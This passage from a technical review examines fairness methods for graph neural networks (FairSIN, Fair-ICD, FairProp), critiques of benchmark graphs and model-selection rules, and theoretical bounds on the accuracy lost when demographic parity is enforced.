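| 10 | 48 | 84 | −36 |

Above δ = 1 the gap returns with the groups reversed, and at δ = 2 it is as large as it was at the start. The reversal doesn't protect anyone, because an attacker can learn that high values now indicate women. Yang and colleagues warn that too large a δ may leak sensitive information "in an opposite direction".

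At δ = 1, the men's 6 and 10 years become 10 and 14, and the women's 2 and 6 years also become 10 and 14. The addition gives the two groups the same average while keeping everyone's position within their own group, which no mask with one value per column can do.

Message passing then multiplies the remaining gap by the usual factor, 1 + P_same − P_diff. On Pokec-n, δ = 0.5 halves the gap and message passing nearly doubles it again, leaving about 0.96g. Only a δ close to 1 helps much on such a graph. Yang and colleagues found that message passing also made the sensitive attribute easier to predict from neutralised features, but it was still much harder to predict from these than from raw features.

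The formula relies on cross-group neighbours being typical of their group, which is doubtful when edges join similar people. Suppose the bank linked each man to women like him, so that the men's female neighbours average 7 years and the women's male neighbours average 5. Adding cross-group features then widens the gap from 4 to (8 + 7δ) − (4 + 5δ) = 4 + 2δ.

FairSIN-F and the full model also need an MLP that can tell the groups apart. When a row doesn't clearly indicate gender, the prediction with the smallest squared error lies between the male and female averages. If the MLP predicts 5 for the average man and 7 for the average woman, instead of 4 and 8, the gap is (1 − 0.5δ)g and disappears at δ = 2 instead of 1.

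Yang and colleagues tried δ values from 0 to 10 with a GCN and found the best compromise on both Pokec graphs at δ = 1, as the formula predicts. But fairness kept improving up to δ = 10, where the formula predicts a reversed gap nine times the original. They attribute the continued improvement to the scarcity of cross-group neighbours. A weak MLP may also contribute, because its additions would cancel less than the formula assumes. Accuracy fell as δ rose, so adding features can reduce accuracy too.

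### The 2024 results

The table gives accuracy and ΔSP with a GCN, averaged over five runs. The "discriminator only" row is the full model with δ set to zero, and the "neutralisation only" row is the full model without its discriminator.

| Method | Pokec-n | Pokec-z | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 68.55, 3.75 | 66.78, 3.95 | 87.55, 6.85 |
| FairGNN | 67.36, 3.29 | 67.65, 1.87 | 82.94, 6.90 |
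| NIFTY | 67.24, 1.22 | 66.74, 6.50 | 82.36, 5.78 |
| FairVGNN | 66.10, 1.69 | 61.64, 1.79 | 84.73, 6.53 |
| FairSIN-G | 68.22, 2.56 | 65.73, 3.53 | 85.57, 6.57 |
| FairSIN-F | 67.96, 1.16 | 66.38, 2.53 | 87.61, 5.54 |
| Discriminator only | 68.35, 2.51 | 65.87, 1.98 | 87.26, 5.93 |
| Neutralisation only | 68.74, 2.22 | 66.42, 2.73 | 87.40, 5.65 |
| Full FairSIN | 69.34, 0.57 | 67.76, 1.49 | 87.67, 4.56 |

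Full FairSIN had the highest accuracy and the lowest ΔSP on all three graphs. Yang and colleagues also tested GIN and GraphSAGE backbones, and in all nine combinations of backbone and graph, FairSIN was more accurate and fairer than the plain network. On Pokec-n, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with a GCN but only 0.3 with GIN and 0.1 with GraphSAGE, well within the variation between runs.

The filtering methods did much worse. FairGNN, NIFTY, FairVGNN and EDITS produced results in 30 combinations of method, backbone and graph, and in 24 of them accuracy was lower than the plain network's. This is the critics' best evidence, and it doesn't depend on any one graph.

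### Does the comparison isolate filtering?

The results show that FairSIN beat four particular methods, but the critics make the broader claim that removing information itself causes the losses.

Yang and colleagues use NIFTY as their example of edge dropping and FairVGNN as their example of feature masking. The lost accuracy could come from other parts of these methods, such as NIFTY's weight rescaling and FairVGNN's discriminator. The comparison includes neither FairDrop nor a simple mask based on correlations.

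FairGNN also filters out sensitive information, and on Pokec-z it beat the plain GCN on both measures, with an accuracy of 67.65 against 66.78 and a ΔSP of 1.87 against 3.95. It also beat plain GraphSAGE on both. FairGNN's results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 1.65 for accuracy and 1.95 for ΔSP with the GCN, so the improvement is uncertain. Still, the results show no sign of the accuracy loss one would expect if removing sensitive information always removed useful signal too.

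On the Bail dataset, FairGNN lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and did not change ΔSP. FairSIN's discriminator alone lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and ΔSP from 6.85 to 5.93. Both methods train a network against an adversary that is trained to predict race from the representation. Most of FairGNN's accuracy loss must therefore come from something other than adversarial removal itself, perhaps its estimator, its covariance penalty or how Yang and colleagues tuned it.

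The discriminator also makes the main result harder to interpret, because full FairSIN both adds features and filters. On Pokec-n, ΔSP was 2.22 with neutralisation alone, 2.51 with the discriminator alone, and 0.57 with both. Neutralisation alone was more accurate than the discriminator alone on all three graphs, but only by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and it was less fair on Pokec-z. With a GCN, adding alone has a slight advantage over filtering alone, and combining them works far better than either.

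Neutralisation has its largest advantage over the discriminator with a GIN on Bail. The plain network had a ΔSP of 7.55, which the discriminator alone lowered to 7.21 and neutralisation alone lowered to 4.38, about as far as the full model. But the discriminator alone also raised accuracy from 83.5 to 85.3, even though it supplies no information about the label. It may have acted as a regulariser, or Yang and colleagues may have tuned their own model more thoroughly than the plain one. Either could explain part of FairSIN's gains in accuracy.

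The versions that only add information are the cleanest test of the argument, and they lost accuracy in five of the six cases in the table. FairSIN-F lost 0.6 points on Pokec-n and 0.4 on Pokec-z, and gained slightly on Bail. FairSIN-G lost accuracy on all three graphs, including 2.0 points on Bail, where a δ of less than 0.2 would be enough for an even mix. Keeping every edge and feature therefore doesn't guarantee the plain network's accuracy, although most of these losses are small compared with the variation between runs. On Pokec-n, FairSIN-F had nearly the same ΔSP as NIFTY and was 0.7 points more accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

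These figures all come from FairSIN's designers. Sasaki has since rerun the method under common settings with three rules for stopping training. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues found it less accurate than FairDrop on Pokec-z (66.74 against 67.83) and less fair (4.65 against 1.87, where lower is fairer). Yang and colleagues found FairSIN the fastest to train of the fairness methods they timed on Bail and Credit, but on Pokec-z Pérez-Peralta and colleagues needed about 19 seconds for it, compared with 10 for FairGNN and less than one for FairDrop.

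### Fair-ICD: swapping neighbours for their counterparts

Wo and colleagues look for cross-group neighbours beyond a person's existing links. Their method, Fair-ICD, pairs each person with a "counterfactual", the person in the other group whose feature row is most similar. It then builds a second graph that keeps every cross-group edge and redirects every same-group edge to the neighbour's counterfactual. For example, if a woman's neighbour is a woman with 5 years in her job, the new edge leads to the man whose feature row is most similar to that neighbour's.

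The method searches for replacements only among the 3 to 25 people most similar to each neighbour, and it sometimes fails because all of them belong to the neighbour's own group. On Pokec-n, the average number of cross-group neighbours rises from 0.73 to 8.13 out of 16.53, and the number of users with no such neighbours falls from 46,134 to 8,183. Complete replacement would have made every neighbour cross-group, but the failed searches happened to leave an almost even mix.

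Fair-ICD's remaining steps resemble FairSIN's. It trains an MLP to predict the average features of a person's new neighbourhood from the person's own features. It then adds this prediction to the person's features before message passing, and applies a discriminator to the final representations.

The rise in cross-group neighbours probably overstates how much gender information Fair-ICD neutralises. Message passing averages neighbours' feature rows, and Fair-ICD chooses each replacement because its row is close to the original neighbour's. If the two rows matched in every column except gender, the replacement would leave the averages of the other columns unchanged, including any proxies for gender. The amplification rule predicts a large effect from an even mix only when the new neighbours are typical of their group, but Fair-ICD selects atypical people.

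With a GCN on Pokec-n, Fair-ICD had an accuracy of 69.06 and a ΔSP of 0.67, close to FairSIN's 69.34 and 0.57. Fair-ICD was more accurate than the plain network with GIN (69.67 against 69.25) and GraphSAGE (69.33 against 69.03), and it reduced ΔSP by more than half with each.

These results don't independently confirm that filtering loses signal, because Wo and colleagues' comparison of strategies reuses Yang and colleagues' figures for the plain GCN and both kinds of filtering. The only new measurements, on a single graph, are for Wo and colleagues' own strategy, "bias-offsetting". This strategy is the complete Fair-ICD, including its discriminator, and Wo and colleagues didn't test it without the discriminator.

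### FairProp: correcting each step of message passing

The method in *FairProp* changes neither the edges nor the input features. It builds on APPNP, a graph network that first runs an MLP on each person's own features and then spreads the results along the edges in ten steps. Each step computes

H_new = (1 − γ) · S · H + γ · H₀,

where H holds everyone's current vectors, H₀ holds the MLP's original output, and S mixes each vector with those of the neighbours. With γ = 0.1, the setting in most of the tests, the original output has a weight of one-tenth at each step.

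After every step, FairProp shifts each person's vector:

h_new = h + (average over everyone) − (average over the person's own group).

If half the applicants are men with an average of 8 and half are women with an average of 4, every man moves down by 2 and every woman up by 2. Both groups then average 6, and the order within each group stays the same.

This is nearly the operation that FairSIN performs at δ = 1. Suppose FairSIN adds exactly the other group's average to each person's features. For a man that gives

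x + m_women = (x − m_men) + (m_men + m_women),

and the same holds for a woman with the roles exchanged. The last bracket is the same number for everyone, and a classifier can absorb it by moving its threshold. So adding the other group's average is equivalent to subtracting one's own group's average. In this idealised case, "adding" and "removing" are two descriptions of one calculation, and what matters is how precisely a method targets the difference between the groups. The equivalence is only approximate for the real FairSIN, which adds a different estimate for each person.

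A single shift at the end would also equalise the averages, but it would move each member of the smaller group further. With 90 men and 10 women, the overall average is 7.6, so each man moves by 0.4 and each woman by 3.6. Correcting at every step lets later steps spread the shifts along the edges. In a simulated graph, this meant that people with many cross-group neighbours moved less than people surrounded by their own group.

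The paper proves that the corrected steps converge to a unique solution. Among all sets of vectors that give both groups the same average, this solution best balances closeness to H₀ with smoothness along the edges. With γ = 0.1, each step reduces the distance to the solution by at least a tenth. Ten steps may therefore leave up to 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the initial distance, although the group averages are exactly equal after every correction.

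Equal averages don't ensure equal approval rates, because the groups can still differ in spread. FairProp has an optional penalty on the spread within each group, but the node-classification results below, averaged over twenty runs, use only the shift.

| Graph | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, APPNP to FairProp | ΔSP, APPNP to FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | age | 80.9 to 80.8 | 3.5 to 0.4 |
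| Recidivism | race | 67.1 to 66.8 | 18.4 to 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | gender | 67.6 to 67.2 | 5.2 to 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | gender | 67.7 to 67.3 | 6.6 to 0.2 |

FairProp lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy and removed at least four-fifths of ΔSP. Its accuracy on Credit is well above the 78% that a model would get by giving everyone the same answer, so its small ΔSP there isn't a sign of near-constant predictions. FairSAD also reached a ΔSP of 0.4 on Credit in these tests, but its accuracy was 78.1%.

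The figures don't show whether FairProp is better than FairSIN, because the comparison leaves out FairSIN. It also uses gender instead of region as the sensitive attribute on the Pokec graphs, and its recidivism graph has 6,172 people, compared with 18,876 in Bail. FairProp needs to know the group of every person, including those it makes predictions about, to compute the shifts, while FairSIN-F needs the attribute only to train its MLP.

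A looser version of FairProp allows the group averages to differ by a set tolerance and changes only the coordinates where they differ by more. If equalising the averages were destroying useful signal, loosening the constraint should restore accuracy. On the four classification graphs, accuracy stayed largely the same as the tolerance grew, while ΔSP began to rise once the tolerance passed about 0.01.

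## Doubts that the usual benchmark graphs can show the cost

Removing edges can reduce accuracy only if the edges were helping. Qian and colleagues checked whether they help by training an MLP, which never uses the edges, alongside a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY. They tuned every model over a range of settings, used the same rule to choose the training epoch for every model, and averaged five runs. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

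| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.36, 7.25 | 71.52, 36.67 | 69.84, 1.78 | 70.40, 4.79 |
| Bail | 88.13, 0.76 | 84.49, 7.43 | 84.50, 7.32 | 77.68, 5.04 |
| Credit | 76.91, 2.26 | 73.58, 11.47 | 73.41, 4.41 | 73.54, 8.56 |
| Pokec-z | 65.18, 2.76 | 69.36, 4.76 | 65.97, 2.41 | 64.47, 3.51 |
| Pokec-n | 67.42, 6.57 | 70.15, 7.84 | 65.71, 5.78 | 65.57, 5.66 |
| NBA | 67.32, 4.00 | 72.02, 2.03 | 70.33, 1.85 | 62.44, 6.21 |

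On Bail, the MLP, which ignores the graph, is 3.6 points more accurate than the GCN and has about a tenth of the GCN's ΔSP. FairGNN barely differs from the GCN. Anyone who wanted accurate predictions and similar positive prediction rates for both groups on this dataset would therefore do best to use the MLP.

This limits what we can learn about filtering from Bail. If a model with no edges is more accurate than a model with all of them, deleting some of them shouldn't hurt. Yet Yang and colleagues found that FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS and FairVGNN each lost 2.8 to 5.2 points of accuracy on Bail with a GCN. Damaged features or difficult training are more likely causes of those losses than missing edges.

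### Why edges built from similarity add little

An edge in the Bail, German or Credit graph means only that two rows of a table are similar. Suppose an applicant with 8 years in the job has edges to applicants with 7, 8 and 9 years. Their average is 8, which is already in the applicant's own row. Apart from noise, the average of the rows most similar to a person's row depends only on that row, so an MLP can learn anything useful in the average without the graph. Averaging can also blur a detail that matters, such as one past default in a row that otherwise resembles its neighbours.

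Qian and colleagues' edge counts show that about 59% of edges in the German dataset join people with the same label. Random links would give 58%, so the edges are almost useless as a guide to credit risk. The figures for Credit are 74% and 66%. For Bail they are 78% and 53%, so Bail's edges carry information about the label, but the features seem to contain it already.

The MLP's lead on Bail may partly reflect a weak GCN. Yang and colleagues' plain GCN reached 87.55% on Bail, and Sasaki's reached 91.28% after training on 60% of the nodes. Neither comparison includes an MLP, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain with better training.

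### The rise in ΔSP on Bail

The GCN's high ΔSP on Bail may come from a difference in base rates. The amplification rule can't explain it, because the edges are almost evenly mixed by race. Qian and colleagues count 41.4% of one racial group and 33.9% of the other as having the positive label, a gap of 7.5 points. A perfect classifier would therefore have a ΔSP of 7.5, and the GCN's is 7.43. Among people whose true label is positive, the edges made almost no difference, with a ΔEO of 4.42 for the MLP and 4.31 for the GCN.

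ΔSP also depends on the backbone. On Bail, Yang and colleagues' plain GraphSAGE had an accuracy of 88.13 and a ΔSP of 1.13, while their GCN had a ΔSP of 6.85. GraphSAGE normally has separate weights for a person's own row, so it can rely on that row much as an MLP does, whereas a GCN has to blend it with the neighbours' rows. The jump in ΔSP on Bail therefore seems to come more from this blending than from edges tending to connect people of the same race.

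### The social graphs do show a benefit

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem with all six graphs is a lack of meaningful information in the edges. Their results contradict this for the three social graphs, where the GCN is 2.7 to 4.7 points more accurate than the MLP, which ignores edges. Dai and Wang (2021) found larger gains, of 4.9 to 7.6 points. *DHG-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. The MLP ranked worst there on accuracy, though best on fairness.

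So the Pokec graphs can show a loss of accuracy, and in Qian and colleagues' runs they did. On Pokec-n, FairGNN was 4.4 points less accurate than the GCN. This loss was larger than the gain from the edges, so FairGNN ended up less accurate than the MLP, and its ΔSP was only 0.8 points lower, well within the variation between runs. On NBA, FairGNN kept about 3 of the 4.7 points that the edges had added.

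Qian and colleagues also object that the plain GCN's ΔSP is already small on the social graphs Pokec-z and NBA, which leaves fairness methods little to improve. They add that the original labels in these graphs have many categories, and that merging them into two simplifies the task and may distort it.

### How the model selection rule changes the result

A network's accuracy and ΔSP fluctuate from one training epoch to the next, so researchers need a rule for choosing which epoch to report. FairGNN's code discards epochs below preset levels of accuracy and AUC and keeps the fairest of the rest. NIFTY's code keeps the epoch with the lowest loss on the validation data, which are labelled nodes set aside for such choices. When NIFTY's designers ran FairGNN for comparison, they kept the epoch with the highest validation AUC instead. Their comparison therefore used a different rule for each method,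 and neither rule considers fairness.

Qian and colleagues applied all three rules to NIFTY with a GCN on German:

| Rule | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest epoch above preset levels | 69.20 | 62.00 | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.20 | 64.75 | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.60 | 64.25 | 5.55 | 1.02 |

The same method can look three times as unfair, or almost eight points less accurate, depending on the rule. But German is a very noisy test. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test set of 250 clients, with about 78 in the smaller group. Changing four or five predictions in that group can move ΔSP from 2.58 to 8.16. In a second set of results for the same comparison, the validation-loss rule gave the lowest ΔSP of the three (1.09) instead of the highest.

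FairGNN on NBA was an extreme case. At the epoch with the highest validation AUC, the model ranked the players well, with a test AUC of 79.80, but predicted that none of them earned more than the median. Its ΔSP and F1 score were therefore both zero.

Qian and colleagues propose a single rule for every method:

1. Find the model's best validation accuracy, AUC and F1 score over all epochs.
2. Keep only the epochs in which all three are at least 95% of their best values.
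3. Among these, choose the epoch with the lowest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO.
4. Repeat with thresholds of 94%, 93%, 92%, 91% and 90%, switching to a new epoch whenever it is fairer than the best so far.

As printed, the procedure always continues to the 90% threshold, so the stricter thresholds affect the outcome only in a tie. A model whose best accuracy is 70% can be represented by results from an epoch with 63% accuracy. The rule is the same for all methods, but it also picks unusually fair epochs of the plain GCN, which makes the bias that a fairness method has to remove look smaller.

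A model can also score well by giving everybody the same prediction, as the MLP seems to have done on Credit. Predicting that everyone will pay gives an accuracy of 77.9% and a ΔSP of zero. The MLP's reported averages and standard deviations match four runs of that kind and a fifth with an accuracy of 73.0% and a ΔSP of 11.3, which is almost identical to the GCN's average. The MLP's AUC is still higher than the GCN's (71.4 against 67.6), so the edges don't seem to help on Credit, but the MLP's apparent advantage in fairness is probably an artefact of the constant predictions.

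Sasaki's benchmark confirms that the stopping rule matters beyond NIFTY. Across several methods and backbones, the stopping rule explained about 38% of the variation in ΔSP on Bail and Credit, but only 2% of the variation in accuracy. On the Pokec graphs, it explained about 15% of the variation in ΔSP.

### Graphs with useful and biased edges

Qian and colleagues built seven new graphs whose edges were meant to both improve predictions and carry bias. Two are fully synthetic, with 5,000 people each. Each person's features combine a vector that depends on the label with one that depends on the sensitive attribute. Each combination of group and label has its own probability of forming edges.

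In the first of these, Syn-1, edges alone can create a gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Two people with a negative label are twice as likely to be linked if both are in group 0 as if both are in group 1 (0.8% against 0.4%). Group 0's negatives therefore get clearer evidence from their neighbours, and the GCN classifies 95.4% of them correctly, compared with 78.9% of group 1's. It wrongly labels the rest as positive, which raises group 1's rate of positive predictions much more than group 0's.

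The researchers also edited the three similarity graphs. For New German, they deleted 4,000 edges between good and bad risks in the larger group and added 2,500 edges between clients with the same gender and the same label. Their two real graphs, Sport and Occupation, consist of Twitter accounts and the follow links between them, with features computed from tweets. The task in Sport is to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, and the sensitive attribute is race. The task in Occupation is to predict whether a user works in psychology or computer science, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

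| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.84, 1.76 | 86.96, 10.97 | 85.06, 1.77 | 80.22, 15.77 |
| Syn-2 | 71.04, 10.52 | 78.98, 22.04 | 74.74, 1.17 | 73.06, 31.87 |
| New German | 71.36, 7.25 | 82.08, 24.52 | 77.52, 18.85 | 74.40, 4.33 |
| New Bail | 88.13, 0.76 | 92.21, 9.99 | 91.61, 9.25 | 80.51, 5.40 |
| New Credit | 76.91, 2.26 | 82.61, 16.86 | 79.02, 6.76 | 75.73, 6.85 |
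| Sport | 66.92, 30.44 | 95.16, 81.13 | 94.53, 78.49 | 88.95, 70.21 |
| Occupation | 78.59, 21.43 | 81.70, 25.24 | 80.92, 22.75 | 78.09, 20.89 |

On all seven graphs, the edges raise accuracy and both fairness methods are less accurate than the GCN. FairGNN loses between 0.6 and 4.6 points but is more accurate than the MLP on every graph. It loses less than one point on New Bail, Sport and Occupation, but it also hardly lowers ΔSP there. Its best result is on Syn-1, where it loses 1.9 points and lowers ΔSP by 9.2. On Syn-2 it nearly eliminates ΔSP but loses more than half of the accuracy that the edges had added.

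NIFTY loses between 3.6 and 11.7 points, and on Syn-2 it makes ΔSP much worse. But on New German it lowers ΔSP far more than FairGNN does. Ranking the two methods on any one of these graphs would be misleading.

New German, New Bail and New Credit are good for testing whether a method can preserve useful edges, but we can learn little from them about the edges in real graphs. Qian and colleagues used the labels to choose which edges to add and delete, so the new edges partly encode the labels. As a result, the GCN's accuracy on German rose by more than ten points.

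Sport has a different weakness, which is that its labels closely follow race. About 93% of its Black athletes play basketball, against 8% of its white athletes, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of about 85. The GCN's ΔSP of 81.13 therefore mostly reflects who plays which sport. The GCN's ΔEO was 3.46, lower than the MLP's 9.00, so by that measure using the edges made predictions fairer.

### Different baselines for Pokec-n

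Even the plain network's ΔSP on Pokec-n differs widely between papers, as do the results for FairGNN:

| Source | Accuracy, plain GNN to FairGNN | ΔSP, plain GNN to FairGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | 70.5 to 70.1 | 9.6 to 0.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 68.55 to 67.36 | 3.75 to 3.29 |
| Dong and colleagues | 67.05 to 68.51 (AUC) | 14.7 to 8.11 |
| Qian and colleagues | 70.15 to 65.71 | 7.84 to 5.78 |
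| Sasaki, large version | 89.13 to 84.78 | 2.59 to 2.89 |
| Sasaki, small version | 66.53 to 66.61 | 7.89 to 4.50 |

The edge counts also differ, probably because the papers count the same edges differently. For the large graph, Dai and Wang list 729,129 edges, Qian and colleagues 517,047 and Sasaki 1,100,663. Sasaki's count is exactly twice the count from Qian and colleagues, plus one edge from each user to themselves. Dai and Wang may count some friendships twice, once from each side.

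The features, splits and labels differ more. Dai and Wang used 59 features and 500 training labels. Yang and colleagues used 266 features, as did Sasaki, who trained on 60% of the labelled users, or about 3,800 people. In Sasaki's small version 45% of the labels are positive, but in the large version only 28% are, so always guessing the more common label would be right 72% of the time. That is more accurate than Dai and Wang's GCN, so the two teams probably divided the working fields into two labels differently.

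Dong and colleagues chose their settings by validation loss and averaged three runs, but the high ΔSP of 14.7 may have another cause. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) took its graphs from PyGDebias, the library that Dong and colleagues used, and lists gender as the sensitive attribute for Pokec-n. If gender is the library's default and Dong and colleagues kept it, 14.7 is a gap between men and women, while the other figures are gaps between regions.

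Credit varies even more. Qian and colleagues' version has 1,421,858 edges, about 95 neighbours per person. Dong and colleagues' has 200,526, about 13 per person, and Sasaki's appears to have about 9. A method that drops edges could behave very differently on these graphs.

The plain network's ΔSP on Pokec-n thus ranges over 12 points, which is more than the reduction reported there for FairSIN (3.2 points) or for FairGNN in its original paper (8.8). This doesn't invalidate either result, because each team compared its method with a plain network on the same data, but a ΔSP from one paper can't be compared with a baseline from another. For example, FairGNN's ΔSP of 8.11 in Dong and colleagues' benchmark is a large improvement on the baseline there, yet it is more than twice the ΔSP of Yang and colleagues' unprotected GCN.

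The size of the improvement doesn't carry over from one study to another either. FairGNN removed 92% of the plain network's ΔSP in Dai and Wang's tests and 12% in Yang and colleagues', and slightly increased it on Sasaki's large version. Small gains in accuracy are also unreliable. FairSIN raised accuracy on Pokec-n by 0.8 points to 69.34%, but the plain GCNs of Dai and Wang and of Qian and colleagues scored above 70%.

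Two replications also found discrepancies. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) tested Graphair, which learns to alter a graph's edges and features. Its results matched the original on NBA but were fairer and less accurate on Pokec. On the advice of Graphair's designers, the replication trained for 10,000 epochs on Pokec, rather than the 500 reported in the original paper. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024) confirmed the original trends on NBA and both Pokec graphs with slightly different numbers, but this required using the original code and asking FairAC's designers for the random seeds.

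### Responses since 2024

Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, also object that the similarity graphs are too uniform, because most people in them have neighbours with the same label. They note that published versions of Pokec have either 59 or 65 features, with no public code to explain the difference, and that most users' labels are missing and can't be recovered.

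Loveland and Koutra found, in theory and in experiments, that a network can be less fair to people whose neighbourhoods are unlike those in its training data. Uniform graphs hide this effect. For a simple network trained on data in which label and sensitive attribute coincide, their formula gives the difference in score between two people with the same label but different sensitive attributes. If everyone has 20 neighbours, of whom 60% typically share the person's label, the difference is 2.6 times as large for two people with 80% as for a typical pair. On real graphs, unfairness rose by up to 24% for people with unfamiliar neighbourhoods.

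They offer three real graphs with complete labels and sensitive attributes. The first covers 11,758 crowd workers, and the task is to predict whether the platform banned them, with language as the sensitive attribute. The second covers 7,016 students on Facebook, and the task is to predict their major. The third is a new sample of 69,949 Pokec users, with five occupations instead of two merged fields. Gender is the sensitive attribute in the second and third graphs.

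Sasaki agrees that the existing graphs are insufficient and adds three large ones from knowledge graphs. Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, accepts the criticism of similarity edges and plans to use Qian and colleagues' generator. Dong and colleagues criticize the scope of Qian and colleagues' work, which tested only two fairness methods. Dong and colleagues' benchmark covers ten methods, but five of its seven graphs are the usual ones.

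Papers on new methods still test them on the old graphs. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses German, Bail, Credit and both Pokec graphs, with data splits from earlier papers, including FairSIN's. The July 2026 tests of Grad2Fair used Bail, Credit and Pokec, plus three synthetic graphs. In June 2026, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compared their method with models that use no edges as well as with other graph networks, so readers can check whether the graph was worth using.

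## Whether removing sensitive information must cost accuracy

A classifier that gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate can lose accuracy for three reasons. The groups may differ in how often the label is positive, so equal rates force some mistakes. A feature may carry information about both the label and the group, so removing the group information can also remove information about the label. Or the filter may remove more than fairness requires. A two-point loss on a benchmark could come from any of these. A better filter can avoid removing too much, but no method that equalizes the rates can avoid the mistakes caused by differing labels.

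### Groups that differ in their labels

In the bank example, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay. If the bank approves 50 of each, it rejects at least 10 men who would repay and accepts at least 10 women who would default. If it approves 60 of each, it can make the right decision for every man, but it accepts at least 20 women who would default. Either way, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, which is the gap between their repayment rates.

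Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for any classifier. Write b for a group's true share of positive labels, r for its share of positive predictions and e for its error rate. Only mistakes can move r away from b, so |b − r| is at most e. The difference in base rates splits into three parts:

b₁ − b₀ = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₁ − r₀) + (r₀ − b₀).

The outer parts are no larger than e₁ and e₀, and the size of the middle part is ΔSP. Therefore

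e₀ + e₁ ≥ base-rate gap − ΔSP.

The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the bound applies to edge dropping, masking, adversaries and neutralisation. In the journal version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that the bound is tight and use a linear program to compute the corresponding bound for more than two groups.

The sum counts both groups equally, whereas accuracy counts people. The cheapest way to reach a ΔSP of zero is to give the smaller group the larger group's base rate, which puts all the mistakes in the smaller group. The overall error is then

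(smaller group's share of people) × (base-rate gap).

This is the two-group case of a formula that *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives for labels fully determined by the features. The table applies it to the group counts in Sasaki's benchmark.

| Graph | Positive labels in the two groups | Base-rate gap (points) | Smaller group's share | Least overall error at ΔSP = 0 |
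|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.4%, 72.8% | 5.6 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Bail | 41.4%, 33.9% | 7.5 | 49% | 3.7% |
| Pokec-n, small | 43.4%, 46.7% | 3.3 | 35% | 1.1% |
| YAGO | 46.5%, 48.6% | 2.1 | 21% | 0.4% |
| DBpedia | 54.6%, 67.1% | 12.5 | 48% | 6.0% |
| Wikidata | 21.3%, 77.0% | 55.7 | 18% | 10.2% |

The last three are Sasaki's knowledge graphs, which link people by ties such as parent and child. In YAGO and DBpedia, the label separates people in politics, government, education and academia from people in arts and entertainment, and the sensitive attribute is whether their nationality is Western or non-Western. In Wikidata, the label is whether the person is a politician, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

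The bound sets a low minimum error on most of these graphs because their groups have similar base rates. Credit has a larger gap in base rates than YAGO but nearly the same minimum error, because so few people belong to its smaller group.

In Wikidata, by contrast, 3,342 of the 15,684 women with a recorded label are politicians, compared with 53,922 of the 70,041 men. A classifier that satisfied parity by labelling 77% of both groups as politicians would mislabel at least 8,700 women, more than half of them, yet could still be 89.8% accurate overall. One that satisfied it by labelling 21% of both groups as politicians would mislabel at least 39,000 men and be at most 54.5% accurate. In both cases, the error rates for women and men sum to at least 55.7 percentage points.

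Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded label. In the Bail dataset, each label is a past bail decision, so some of the "mistakes" caused by enforcing parity are departures from those decisions. If the decisions were unfair, departing from them may be no loss.

### Why the bound often costs nothing

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of a classifier's error rates on the two groups, and most classifiers are already far above it. The bank's model from the first section had error rates of 19% for men and 15% for women. These add up to 34 points, well above the minimum of 20 under parity, so the bound doesn't rule out equal approval rates with no extra mistakes.

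Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows the same slack. They trained a network on US census records to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year, with an adversary that guessed gender from the last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a gap of 19.7 points.

| Weight on the adversary | ΔSP | Lower bound on the sum of error rates | Actual sum | Overall error |
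|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 20.1% |

As the weight increased to 5, the bound rose by almost 16 points but the actual sum rose by only 2. The network removed most of ΔSP and lost 0.9 points of accuracy.

A bank with many borderline applicants can change its approval rates with little loss of accuracy. If an applicant repays with probability p, approving them is right with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p. Reversing the better decision therefore lowers expected accuracy for that applicant by |2p − 1|, which is 0.8 when p = 0.9 but only 0.1 when p = 0.55.

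Once labels are uncertain in this way, the base-rate gap is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost by requiring parity. Suppose every man repays with probability 0.6 and every woman with probability 0.8. The gap is 20 points, but the most accurate policy approves everybody, so requiring parity doesn't reduce accuracy. Now suppose half the men repay with probability 0.9 and half with 0.3, while every woman repays with probability 0.6. Both base rates are 60%, so the gap is zero. The most accurate policy approves the safer half of the men and all the women, and it is right 70% of the time if the groups are equally large. The most accurate way to equalise approval rates is to reject half the women at random, which lowers accuracy to 65%.

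Xian and colleagues derive the exact minimum loss of accuracy for the general case. They take each group's distribution of true probabilities and find the most accurate way to turn both distributions into decisions with the same share of approvals. With two labels, this means setting a separate approval threshold for each group and breaking ties at random. If the scores are the true probabilities, no other classifier with the same ΔSP and the same inputs is more accurate.

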